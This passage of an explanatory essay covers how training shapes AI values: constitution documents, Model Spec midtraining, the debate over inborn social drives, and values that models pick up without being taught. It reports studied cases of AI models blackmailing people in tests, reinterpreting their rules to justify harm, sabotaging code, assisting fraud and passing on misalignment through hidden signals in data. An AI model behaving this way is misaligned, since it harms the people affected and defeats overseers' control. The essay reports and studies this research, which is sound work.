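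The advice data worked with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of temptation scenarios. It also generalised further, since in the advice data a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, while in the tests the model itself can act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a wider set of alignment tests.

These results suggest that reasons help, but the responses may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers got the better scenarios by telling the model that wrote them to be honest, transparent and respectful of rules. The presence of reasons also doesn't seem to be enough. Advice that the model had not rewritten (the last row of the table) presumably contained reasons too, yet it hardly helped. The content of the reasons and how well they fitted the constitution seem to have mattered a great deal.

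Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model, on documents explaining an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant stated the preferences.

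After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese fitted either value, and the explanation each model had learned earlier from the documents acted as a prior that determined how it generalised.

The researchers also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained them, and the third added subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Both longer versions reduced misconduct in tests like the one with Kyle, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the figures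 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

More examples can partly make up for missing documents. Models trained first on documents about their specification needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to behave as well as models without that training. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct without the documents, and the test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) extends the idea of spillover by training models on one value at a time and measuring how their adherence to other values changes.

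The tests measured conduct in unfamiliar situations where behaving well meant giving something up, so they are better evidence than a quiz would be of whether models trained in this way care about the norms or just know more about them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. However, models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name. Some of what the models had learned was evidently about a character called Claude, and did not reliably guide them outside that role.

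These methods have not solved the problem across the industry either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Does caring need inborn social drives?

Even if training changes what a model does, it might not give it a motive as dependable as a person's. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks that an advanced system that wants to follow a culture's norms can learn them without too much difficulty, and that the hard part is making it want to. People want to follow norms because of inborn social drives. Circuits deep in the brain make some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant, and the rest of the brain learns from these signals. An AI that learned in a similar way would therefore need rewards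 with a similar function.

In a related proposal from 2022, Cameron Berg suggested identifying the algorithms in the brain that produce prosocial behaviour and building them into AI systems. If this worked, designers could copy what makes people care about one another and let the system learn the rest, without having to write down human values.

Byrnes's approach distinguishes a motive to follow norms from a list of norms. A developer who wants an assistant to behave well in London could train it to obey 500 rules that Londoners seem to follow, or train it to want to follow London's norms, whatever they are. An assistant with this motive would have a reason to keep learning when it found a mistake in the list or when customs changed. But it would also adopt cruel norms in a cruel community, so the motive alone would not make it good.

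People with psychopathy provide some of the evidence for Byrnes's view. Some of them understand the norms they grew up with and can imitate them, but don't want to follow them. This shows that people can know a norm without being motivated to follow it. It is weaker evidence that the missing motive is an inborn drive specific to social life, because some psychologists trace psychopathy to a lack of fear or to difficulty learning from punishment.

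The weakest premise in the argument is that AI must get its motives the way people do. A language model has no inborn wish for approval, but it learns to imitate people who have one, and fine-tuning can make considerate behavior more likely. Byrnes can reply that imitation is not how the brain acquires its values. A future system that learned mainly by pursuing rewards might keep only the habits its rewards supported. That is a reasonable concern about such systems, but it doesn't show that today's language models need a copy of human drives, which nobody has described precisely enough to copy.

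Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put more weight on learning. In their 2022 shard theory, a person's values form as rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. A toddler who enjoys juice comes to seek it out when it is nearby, and more complex values grow out of many such experiences. Turner and Pope argue that genes cannot simply install a value such as honesty, because the brain has to learn the concept first and genes cannot specify in advance where in the brain it will end up. If general learning processes produce human values, the right training might produce similar values in AI.

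People come to care deeply about things evolution could not have anticipated, such as a football club or a style of music. Heyes's account of norm learning also fits this view. The training studies show that a few thousand examples can change a language model's conduct in many areas at once, for better or worse. Supporters of the learning view go further and suggest that rewarding every sympathetic thought directly in the brain could make a person care about creatures they find repugnant. Nobody has done that experiment, so it illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it.

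Turner and Pope also accept that genes provide the rewards, and this is where their argument is weakest. Nearly everyone they could cite as an example of learned values grew up with human rewards, including any social ones, so we cannot infer from human development that the same learning process would produce similar values without those rewards. They can reply that developers may not need to copy the brain's rewards, because developers can choose and adjust an AI's. But developers would then have to know which rewards produce which values, and emergent misalignment surprised even specialists.

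Byrnes also answers the argument about genes. An inborn circuit does not need to locate a learned concept if it can react to something simpler. For example, a crude detector for scuttling movements could set off fear, and the child would learn to connect the fear with spiders. Similar detectors for faces or voices could help start social learning. The two sides therefore agree that values depend on both inborn rewards and learning, and disagree mostly about how specialised the rewards must be.

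Language models can't easily settle this. They often act considerately without inborn social drives, which is evidence that not every AI needs such drives to behave well, but they learned from text written by people who have them. Researchers could learn more by training agents from scratch, without human text, giving some general rewards and others rewards for other agents' wellbeing or approval. They could then remove the rewards and see which agents kept following the norms.

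### Values that nobody set out to teach

Another objection to any plan to teach values deliberately is that children often pick up the values around them more than the ones adults try to teach. Suppose a boy's parents and teachers tell him that stealing is wrong, but his friends steal, never get caught and boast about it. He may well conclude that stealing is fine as long as adults don't find out. Byrnes suspects that children learn culture mostly from their peers and older children, and far less from their parents' generation.

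The 2011 protest experiment fits this objection, since three-year-olds protested equally often whether or not they had been taught. But deliberate statements can work too. House and colleagues' videos of local adults made children more willing to share. The children made a single choice soon after watching a video, so the result does not show that such statements would outweigh years among friends who disagreed.

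For a language model, the pretraining text is a little like the boy's friends, and fine-tuning is like his parents' lessons. Kutasov and colleagues think their models blackmailed people mainly because safety training had not covered such situations, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. Many of the stories about AI in the pretraining text are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. When the researchers added documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The added stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

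Models can also pick up traits from data that seems to express no values. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code produced lists of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, so checking each example for bad content would not have revealed the problem.

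The objection therefore weakens the idea that a developer can give a model good values just by telling it what they are. It leaves open whether training can shape values, since a child who copies his friends has learned from experience too. Developers also have an advantage over parents, who can't rewrite what their child's friends say. Developers can choose much of the text a model reads and add more of their own, although they can't yet predict everything the model will learn from it.
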